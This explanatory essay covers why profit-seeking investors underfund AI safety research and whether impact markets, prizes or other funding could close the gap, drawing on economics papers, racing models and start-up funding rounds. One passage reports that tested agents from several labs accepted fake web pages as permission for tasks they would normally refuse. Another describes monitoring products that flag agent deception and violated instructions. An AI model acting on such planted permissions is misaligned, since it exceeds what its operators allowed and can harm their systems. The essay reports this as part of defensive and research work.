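# Why for-profit investors underfund public-good AI safety research, and whether impact markets can change that

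## Background: safety research, public goods and the two ways to pay for research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a system), evaluation (measuring what a system can do and how it behaves) and security (protecting systems from theft, tampering and misuse). Companies, universities, government institutes and charities do some of it. Much of it benefits people who did not pay for it, so investors who fund it can seldom collect its full value. Impact markets, in which donors or governments pay for good results after they are achieved, are one proposal for letting investors collect more of that value.

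*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures that still occur. It leaves out policy research and limits the subject to making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, so this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. An investor who funds such measures may earn money from the added capability but not from the added safety.

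### Three pieces of safety work

As a language model processes a prompt and produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot interpret directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for putting activations into words. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, which encourages descriptions that contain information about the activation.

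The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language. This led the team to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but not the answers. The descriptions can contain false details, so the team reads them for recurring themes and checks its conclusions by other means.

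To test a model for dangerous abilities without examining its internals, a tester gives it a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into practice computer systems, and counts how many it completes. Casper and colleagues list harder tests of offensive hacking ability among the current priorities, because developers and governments need to know when a model could give attackers substantial help. If the test's makers publish the tasks and the scoring method, anyone with access to a model can run the test on it.

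The third example is Watcher, a product from Apollo Research, a group that studies how AI systems might deceive the people who run them. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its non-profit home to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Watcher is for businesses that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Apollo Research reports that Watcher flags more than twenty kinds of failure in what an agent does, including violated instructions, deception and dangerous code, and that it monitors trillions of tokens (fragments of text) a month for engineering teams at growing technology firms and multinational companies.

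### Public goods, externalities and spillovers

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop non-payers from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for every passer-by, and the people who paid for it cannot stop their neighbours from using the light.

Economists have names for the combinations of these two conditions. The table uses international-scale examples from Blomquist and colleagues.

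| | The owner can keep non-payers out | Nobody can keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish in the ocean |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

Anthropic's method for describing activations belongs in the bottom right corner. The team released its training code and trained versions for popular open models, which anyone can use freely, including rival laboratories. The company had done the same with an earlier interpretability method (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Secrecy might not have kept others out for long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

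A company can still have its own reasons to pay for work that it gives away. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic needs interpretability tools for its own models, but that need limits what it will spend on them, however much they are worth to everyone else.

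A published test, like a street lamp, is a public good, but its questions can end up in training data. Models can then score well from memory, which makes the test less informative for everyone who uses it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this problem for AI benchmarks in general, as well as a second problem, that models improve until they can answer nearly every question. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction. Because of these two problems, someone has to keep paying for new questions.

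Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions protected while making the procedures public. An owner who did that could also charge for each run, which would make the test a club good. The people who make safety work therefore partly decide how open it is to non-payers, but a test behind a fee reaches fewer of the people who could use it.

Watcher is a club good from the start. Serving one customer takes little or nothing from another, but a business without access gets no monitoring, so the supplier can charge for it. Some of the benefit still goes to people who don't pay, for example when monitoring stops an agent from damaging a stranger's computer system.

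The stranger's gain is an externality, a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. Everyday examples are usually harms, such as smoke from a householder's firewood drifting into the garden next door. The householder and the merchant were both content with the price of the wood, but neither took the neighbour's discomfort into account in the sale.

Research produces a kind of beneficial externality called a spillover, which is the part of its value that goes to people other than those who paid for it. For example, suppose a farmer gives up a field for a season to try a new variety of bean. If it thrives, neighbours who saw the result plant it the next year, without having risked anything.

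Spillovers create a gap between a project's private return, which the investor earns, and its social return, which everyone together gains. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, gives COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how large the gap can be. The capacity to make three billion courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40, less than 1% of that value. Spillovers account for only part of the difference. CGD also blames imitators, governments that use their size as buyers to force prices down, and political pressure on what a company may charge in a crisis.

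Markets do not always underfund safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it is not fully paid for the surplus that its safety spending creates. This result is theoretical and concerns spending on products, but it suggests that underspending has less to do with a general indifference to safety than with who gains from the spending.

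### What a grantmaker wants and what an investor wants

A grant is money that the recipient does not have to pay back. The grantmaker, usually a foundation or a public agency, wants as much good as possible for each dollar. It also has reason to ask what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual), since paying for work that would have gone ahead anyway achieves little. Spillovers count in a project's favour, because a safety method does the most good when every laboratory copies it.

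An equity investor buys part of a company and makes money if the company distributes profits or if somebody later buys the stake for more than it cost. Many investors in young companies work through venture funds, which pool other people's money and typically have about ten years to return it. These investors need a return within the fund's lifetime, and they need customers who will pay for what the company makes. A method that every laboratory copies for free may provide none of these things.

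Suppose that a project costs $1 million, has a one in ten chance of preventing $100 million of harm, and would produce a published method but no product to sell. For a grantmaker, the expected benefit is $10 million, ten times the cost. A for-profit investor expects to lose the whole $1 million whether or not the project succeeds.

Exploratory research is also harder to fund because it needs money at the start, before anybody knows whether there will be something to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI systems, argues that these upfront costs and the spillovers together probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. It infers this from the economics of research in general, without measuring the shortfall.

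Apollo Research takes money from both investors and philanthropists. It raised a seed round, the first substantial sale of shares in a young company, to build its product side, and investors offered more than it wanted to take. Its governance work and some of its research still rely partly on philanthropy. This split roughly matches the difference between work a supplier can charge for and work it cannot. The round is weaker evidence about investors who care only about profit, since Apollo Research says it chose to work with people who understand and support its mission.

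### Push and pull funding

A funder who wants research that the market will not supply can use push or pull funding. Push funding pays for work before it is done, usually through a research grant. For example, the US National Science Foundation's grants for digital libraries supported the work at Stanford on PageRank, the web-page ranking method on which Google was founded. Pull funding pays for results once they exist. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Both examples come from *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026), which matches payment methods to the problems they suit.

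The main difference is who bears the risk of failure. The funder loses the money if a grant leads nowhere but keeps it if nobody wins a prize, in which case the competitors lose whatever they spent. Pull funding such as prizes therefore gives people a stronger reason to succeed. The funder also doesn't have to guess in advance which team or approach is best, because teams that doubt their chances tend to stay away.

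The drawback is that somebody has to finance the work until the payment arrives, and private firms and university laboratories pay more for capital than governments do. The longer the wait, the more this adds to the cost. Clancy and colleagues warn that teams short of cash may drop out even when they have the most promising ideas, so a prize can lower the overall chance of success even as it makes the remaining competitors work harder.

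Ordinary pull funding also requires the funder to define success in advance. Clancy and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with AI safety. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like, or how to test for one. A vague promise wouldn't solve the problem, because the funder could later declare that the result fell short and keep the money, and researchers who foresee this will put in less effort. When the funder can't define success but can identify capable teams, the framework favours paying for attempts through research contracts, joint ventures and actively managed research programmes.

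Any scheme that pays for safety research by results has to answer that serious objection. In an impact market, profit-seeking investors fund a project at the start in return for a share of any later payment for its results. Once the results exist, a donor, foundation or government pays for those it judges valuable. Manifold's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, a page written to recruit such payers, compares the arrangement to venture capital for charity.

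The investors would fund the research team until the payment arrived, and the payer could judge the work after seeing it instead of defining success years ahead. But the investors would be betting on the payer's future judgement and good faith as well as on the research. Can the promise of a later payment on those terms persuade them to finance safety work they would otherwise pass over?

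## Why investors cannot collect the benefits of safety research

Whether a later payment could persuade investors to fund safety research depends on how much of the research's value they cannot collect without it. Safety research usually produces several benefits, and an investor collects a different share of each. For example, Anthropic's method for putting activations into words helped the company trace Claude's replies in the wrong language to faulty training data, which improved the product for paying customers. Rival laboratories can use the method for free. It might also reveal a dangerous goal in a future model in time to prevent harm, which would benefit people with no connection to Anthropic.

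The value of safety work therefore consists of reliability that customers will pay for, knowledge that rivals can copy, and a lower chance of catastrophe.

Reliability is the easiest benefit of safety research to sell. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. A safer chatbot saves the agencies money, and they bargain with the developer over the fee for using it, so the developer gets some of the saving and the agencies keep the rest. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors like this one but not catastrophes.

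Knowledge gives a company an advantage only while its rivals lack it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may even delay releasing an AI product so that they can learn for free from the experiments of rivals that release first and bear the expense.

A lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone, but a developer can't charge everyone for it. The same problem arises with smaller harms to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, not the developer.

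### The investor's test and society's test

An investor will finance a project if it is likely to bring in at least its cost plus the return that the same money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Society should want the project if all its benefits together reach that sum, whoever receives them. In symbols:

- The investor's test: *aR* + *bK* + *cC* ≥ *I* × (1 + *r*)ᵀ
- Society's test: *R* + *K* + *C* ≥ *I* × (1 + *r*)ᵀ

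*R* is the value of the added reliability, *K* the value of the knowledge and *C* the value of the lower chance of catastrophe. The investor collects fractions *a*, *b* and *c* of these values, respectively. *I* is the cost, *r* the required yearly return and *T* the number of years until the money comes back. For simplicity, *r* is the same for society and the private investor, although society might accept a lower return.

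Suppose a project costs $1 million, takes three years and has expected benefits of $50 million. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Benefit | Worth to everyone | Collected by the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Knowledge that rivals copy | $8 million | $100,000 |
| Lower chance of catastrophe | $40 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$50 million** | **$700,000** |

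The company can charge a little more for a more reliable product, though its customers keep most of the gain. It also earns a little more from a few months' head start on its rivals. Nobody pays it for lowering the chance of catastrophe. Society gets benefits worth fifty times what the project cost, but the investor gets only $700,000, which is less than the cost. An investor who wants 15% a year would need $1.52 million.

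The investor in this example collects 1.4% of the benefits and would have funded the project if that share had been just over 3%. An extra $820,000 at the end of the three years would change the decision, so an impact market would need to pay only a small part of the project's value.

Uncertainty makes the project even less attractive. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for risk, which is the investor's risk aversion multiplied by the standard deviation of the return (a measure of how widely the possible results vary). The expected return includes only what the investor receives, unless someone deliberately adds the effects on other people. If the project has a one in ten chance of returning $7 million and otherwise returns nothing, the expected return is still $700,000, but the standard deviation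 is $2.1 million. An investor with a risk aversion of 0.1 would value the project at $490,000.

### The argument from Nelson and Arrow

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) describes the general form of this problem. Basic research often turns out to be useful somewhere its sponsor did not expect, so a company with one product may have no use for most of what it discovers. It will also struggle to sell a discovery before anyone knows what it is good for, and the delay before any income arrives discourages it further. Nelson expected companies with many lines of business to support more basic research because they have more chances to use a surprising result. This may help explain why large AI developers pay for some safety research.

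Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives several reasons to expect a competitive economy to spend too little on research. Research is risky, and inventors can collect only part of its value. Information also costs almost nothing to reuse once somebody has it. If it is free, everyone who could benefit from it will use it, but the inventor earns nothing. Any higher price rewards the inventor but turns some of those users away.

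Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. For example, if a small team finds a way to make a company's AI system leak private data, the company will want proof before it pays, but a full demonstration may give away the finding. Patents solve this problem for some inventions, since the inventor can describe them in public and still charge for their use. They probably help less with methods for training or testing a model, because a rival can alter a method slightly or use it unseen on its own computers.

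### How much innovators keep

*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation after the Second World War. They kept around 7% in the first year, but their profit then fell by about a fifth each year because of imitation, expiring patents and better products. At that rate, they would keep less than 3% of the surplus by the fifth year.

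The 2.2% includes only profit above the normal return on an investment. On average, innovators recovered their costs, earned what the money could have earned elsewhere, and also kept 2.2% of the surplus. A small share can therefore be enough to attract investors when the research leads to something they can sell. The investor in the example above does not earn even the normal return.

The share of value that companies keep also varies widely between industries. Pharmaceutical companies may keep a large part of the value they create because they have well-defined products and strong patents. Published safety research is closer to weather forecasting, which relies on knowledge that anyone can use and passes the gains from better methods to customers through lower prices.

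Investors can overestimate how much of an innovation's value they will collect. NBER describes a calculation by Nordhaus about the technology boom of the late 1990s. If companies could keep 90% of the value of their innovations, faster progress would have justified a rise of about $6 trillion in what they were worth, close to the actual rise. Under his own estimate of the share innovators keep, it would have justified a rise of only $400 billion. Investors may therefore fund some research because they are too optimistic, but this is an unreliable source of funding.

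In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) compared the private and social returns to research, using data on American companies from the 1980s and 1990s. A company's research can help others that work on similar technology. It can also take sales from competitors, which adds to the company's private return but is not a gain to society. To separate these effects, they used patents to measure how close companies were in technology and sales to measure how close they were in the market. Even after allowing for sales taken from rivals, they estimated a social return of about 55%, compared with a private return of about 21%. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the exercise with later data in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and found a social return about four times the private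 return.

These ratios look much smaller than the gap Nordhaus found because the two methods measure different things. Nordhaus compared innovators' extra profit with the whole surplus, including consumers' gains. Bloom and his colleagues measured the return on additional research spending and mainly counted its effects on companies.

The argument about copying also applies to safety research, but the ratios are a poor guide to it. Researchers estimated them from sales, productivity and stock-market values, which don't show the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. They also studied research that companies chose to pay for, so the data would leave out safety projects that may never start because they have nothing to sell. Both points suggest that the gap is wider for safety research.

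However, safety work that also makes AI systems more capable may have a lower social return. If greater capability brings more danger, part of the spillover is harmful, and a high private return is not evidence that a project is good for society.

### Avoided disasters and limited liability

Suppose an investor pays for a project that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If the catastrophe happens anyway, nobody collects anything. If it doesn't, the investor owns the same shares, at the same prices, as one who paid nothing, and is poorer by the cost of the project. The investor has bought a slightly better chance of keeping existing wealth, and everyone else has received the same improvement for free.

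Because victims can sue, a company may have to pay for some of the harm it causes outsiders. But it cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and limited liability means that its shareholders lose at most what they invested. For example, an uninsured company worth $100 billion might have a product with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can lose at most $100 billion. A profit-seeking company would turn down a $2 billion safety programme that halved the chance of an accident, because the programme would save the company only $500 million on average, even though it would save society $10 billion.

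Companies that are struggling to survive have even less reason to worry about a distant lawsuit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the race for market dominance distorts companies' safety choices much as the risk of insolvency does, and that start-ups probably feel both pressures despite their high valuations. It proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, because insurers would then insist on minimum safety measures. This would give companies a reason to buy safety work that lowered their premiums. It would do less for exploratory research, which may not reduce any particular company's premium.

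### Why competing developers choose too little safety

Safety work uses money, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead of its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

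When enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The reason, Dziuda told the University of Chicago in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. With few competitors, giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer, because the firm can afford more safety work as well as more speed. With many, it would increase the danger, so investors or donors who simply give developers more money might make matters worse.

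Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how strong these pressures could be. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out every laboratory's stake. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn, so with the numbers Gan uses, each month of delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

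A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. For a group of laboratories that act together to maximise their joint value, the threshold is low. Delay costs them only the interest on a later payoff, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A laboratory that races against two others counts only a third of the danger it adds, so a month has to be three times as useful before it will wait, which raises the threshold to 0.75%. Waiting also makes it less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the field, and this adds another 7.5%. The formula for the racing threshold is

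*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly interest rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, the threshold comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold for laboratories that act together.

| Situation in Gan's scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
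|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed does not help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule that maximises their joint value | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose *κ* so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The calculation shows how strongly the prize would have to motivate laboratories to produce such a race. The numbers are not forecasts, and they are not evidence that real laboratories behave this way.

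Racing can also cancel part of the benefit of safety research. If safety research in Gan's scenario became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond to the lower danger by going faster, so the chance falls only to 66%. A rule requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance to about 54%, even though the laboratories would put all the rest into research on more capable systems.

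In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the period. A laboratory that did this alone would give up revenue, while its rivals would also benefit from the lower risk.

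The models differ on how rivals would react to one careful laboratory. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the laboratory's commitment to caution is believable. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only when the prize is large compared with what a laboratory keeps if it does not win, and may otherwise speed up. One laboratory's restraint also achieves much less in that model than a rule for all laboratories. An investor who pays for extra caution at a single laboratory may therefore get little in return, even in safety.

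Laboratories can agree more easily if they care about harm to other people. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster, and finds that they have more reason to slow down if they also consider any of the losses to the rest of society. In September 2026 six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't limit speed or set penalties, so each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

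In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants often chose unsafe development even when it exposed them to the highest level of private risk, and they chose it more often when they were behind. The rules made unsafe development faster and more rewarding, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large those advantages are for AI companies.

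### Could investors who own a bit of everything pay?

Many pension funds and index funds hold shares in thousands of companies. Such a fund gains little when one AI company takes business from another, since it owns shares in both. It would also lose money in a catastrophe that damaged the whole economy. On this view, diversified investors already bear much of the harm and should be willing to pay for safety research themselves.

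Gan's scenario gives the argument some support. The common rule in the table is roughly what a single owner of all three laboratories would choose, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% even if that owner has no concern for outsiders. Much of the improvement comes from ending the contest for the prize, which a shared owner would want to do. The contest accounts for 91% of the difference if Gan removes it first and 39% if Gan removes it last, an average of 65%. But to achieve this, the owner would have to control how fast the laboratories go. A fund with a small stake in each can only vote and persuade, and founders or investors with most of their wealth in one laboratory would still want it to win.

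Paying for research is harder to justify. Suppose a fund has $5 trillion invested and would lose all of it in a catastrophe. Comparing its gain with society's requires a value for human life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses about $10 million per person, the figure US government agencies commonly use to set safety rules. For some 340 million Americans, that comes to $3,400 trillion. In the earlier example, the lower chance of catastrophe was worth $40 million, which implies a risk reduction of about one in 85 million. The fund's own gain from that reduction is about $59,000, far less than the project's $1 million cost.

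Twenty funds of this size would together gain about $1.2 million, just enough to cover the project's cost. But each would gain the same $59,000 if only the other nineteen paid, and savers could move their money to a fund that had not contributed. A fund could justify paying alone only for a project that lowered the risk by one in five million, which would be worth $680 million to society for each $1 million spent. Such projects may exist, but many worthwhile ones fall far below that standard.

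Diversification lets an investor ignore most of the penalty for risk in Tomei and colleagues' formula, because the failure of one research project has little effect on a fund with thousands of investments. The project in the example would then be worth its full $700,000 to the fund, plus the $59,000. That total is still less than the project costs.

### How large the shortfall might be

Jones uses the same $10 million to estimate how much the United States should spend. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of that figure, or $100,000, to an average American. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so people should in principle be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove such a risk. How much they should spend also depends on what the spending achieves.

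In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in about ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. The best choice under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk, so the chance of extinction falls from 1% to 0.67%.

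The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%. If it would remove four-fifths, the best share is 12.5%, which is also below the main case because less money is then enough to remove most of the removable risk.

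The best amount to spend is zero if the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. By the end of the ten years, the remaining life of an average 40-year-old is worth about 120 times a year's income in today's terms. Multiplying this by the removable risk of 0.5% gives 0.6 of a year's GDP, the most that removing it could be worth. Multiplying again by the fraction of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (one half) and by the number of years (ten) gives a benefit of roughly $3 for the first dollar spent. The benefit would fall below $1 if spending were five times less effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

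The same number shows why individuals don't pay. The first dollar produces about $3 of benefit, but 340 million people share it, so the person who spent the dollar gets back about a millionth of a cent.

Because the true values are uncertain, Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with different values. For example, the risk varied between 0% and 2%, and the fraction of it that spending a year's GDP would remove varied between 0% and 99%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. The calculation leaves out the welfare of future generations, and including it would raise the amounts. But Jones chose the ranges for effectiveness without data on what safety spending has achieved, and the averages depend on that choice.

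Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach higher figures by asking a different question. They calculate what share of yearly consumption a benevolent planner would give up forever to remove the risk that advanced AI kills everyone while keeping the rapid growth it brings. With a 1% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes control and a further 1% chance of it fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. The share is about 25% if AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With a 10% chance of immediate extinction and no later risk, it rises to 87.5%.

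These figures are what the planner would pay to remove the danger completely. They don't estimate how much of the danger research could remove, and the planner should pay nothing for research that does not work. The figures also depend on how strongly the planner dislikes risk. Growiec and Prettner use a fairly low value for risk aversion. With the higher values that most studies of individuals support, the planner would give up almost all consumption to remove the danger.

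Actual spending is tiny beside any of these figures. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Even a hundred times the 2020 figure would be less than 2% of that. His figure covers anything that lowers the risk, not only research. Jones mentions a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, as one way to raise the money. The tax would pay for safety research whether or not anybody expected to profit from the research.

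## The safety work that private capital does fund

In 2025 and 2026, venture funds invested in AI safety companies that test models for dangerous abilities, study how models work internally, monitor AI agents, prove that software meets its specification, or insure businesses against agents' mistakes. These companies mostly sell reliability and security to customers who would otherwise bear the losses from failures. Their work may also benefit other people, but no customer pays for a lower chance of global catastrophe.

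### What the customers buy

Businesses often cannot see what their AI agents are doing. An agent works with a real employee's credentials, so existing security tools treat even its risky actions as approved. *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable* (Dina, 2026) describes a product for this problem. Dante's platform finds the agents running in a company's systems, including any that nobody approved, and assigns each one a named human owner. It also records each agent's instructions, its actions and the data it touched. Dante tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and found that they accepted fake web pages as permission for tasks they would normally refuse.

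Other companies sell similar products, including Geordie AI (Fortune, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, 2026) and Kontext, whose software controls what agents can do in a company's systems (Beinsure, *Kontext raises $4 mn for AI agent runtime security*, 2026).

AI developers need to know whether a new model could help attackers and whether it can withstand attacks. The Israeli company Irregular tests for both, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Irregular (2025) reported that it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and already had millions of dollars in annual revenue. Sequoia Capital, which invested in Irregular, explains in *Partnering with Irregular* that testing models before their release lets the company see threats that other firms can't. A published set of hacking tests would help every developer and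 government, but it wouldn't give its makers that advantage.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for inspecting a model, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. The company used interpretability to halve one language model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It also examined a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente, and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. A medical customer might want this kind of analysis without caring about AI safety.

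Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys stated rules. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, but specialists have needed months or years to write one by hand. Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, explains how Sequent's product, Alan, speeds this up. Engineers state a rule in plain language, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance. An AI system then searches for a proof, and a separate checker that uses no AI verifies every step.

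Sequent's first paying customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Curve, had already suffered from this kind of mistake. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in a programming tool to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, had accidentally introduced the flaw two years earlier. Curve keeps users' deposits in pools, and Alan has proved a fixed limit on how much any user could extract from one type of pool.

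The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI suppliers and their customers against agent failures. It tests agents against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and offers better terms for safer systems (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require a company to take specific steps before certifying it. However, an insurer has little reason to price damage beyond its policy limit.

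### Who puts up the money

The table gives examples of funding rounds. Series A and Series B are the larger rounds that usually follow a seed round.

| Company | Round | Lead investor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $150 million Series B, February 2026 | B Capital | Goodfire |
| Irregular | $80 million, September 2025 | Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures | Irregular |
| AIUC | $15 million seed, July 2025 | Nat Friedman's NFDG | Insurance Journal |
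| Dante Security | $10 million seed, November 2026 | NFX | Dina |
| Kontext | $4 million, September 2026 | 42CAP | Beinsure |
| Sequent | $2.2 million pre-seed, November 2026 | Metaplanet and Frachtis | Dina |

These six rounds total about $261 million, 88% of which went to Goodfire and Irregular. Goodfire had also raised $50 million in an earlier round led by Menlo Ventures (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

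The sums are small compared with investment in AI as a whole. An essay by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate of about $190 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025. The total in the table is less than 0.2% of that.

Ordinary venture investors led most of these rounds. The exception is Sequent's, which was co-led by Metaplanet, the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn co-founded Skype, has long supported work on the dangers of AI, and led Anthropic's Series A in 2021.

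Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, founded another investor with a safety mission, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF). In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston lists AIUC among the fund's investments. The others include Lucid Computing, which uses cryptography to confirm where an AI model is running, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which protects small businesses from attacks. SAIF has also backed companies working on biological threats, fact verification and data-centre security.

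Ralston wants these companies to make money, and he describes investors in safety start-ups as "chasing returns". SAIF's mission therefore affects which markets it invests in more than whether it expects a profit. An investor like SAIF adds most when it funds a company that other investors would have turned down. AIUC is weak evidence that SAIF does this, because ordinary venture funds also invested in it. Sequent might have found other money too, since it had a product and a customer.

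Some investors may also use what the companies make. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* notes that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology and talent. An investor with such aims may accept a lower financial return because it also benefits from using the work.

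Each of these companies sells to customers who have a problem of their own, such as an agent that leaks data or a program that loses deposits. Each can also withhold the result from people who don't pay. Dante can close an account, AIUC can refuse cover, and Curve's proof applies only to Curve's code.

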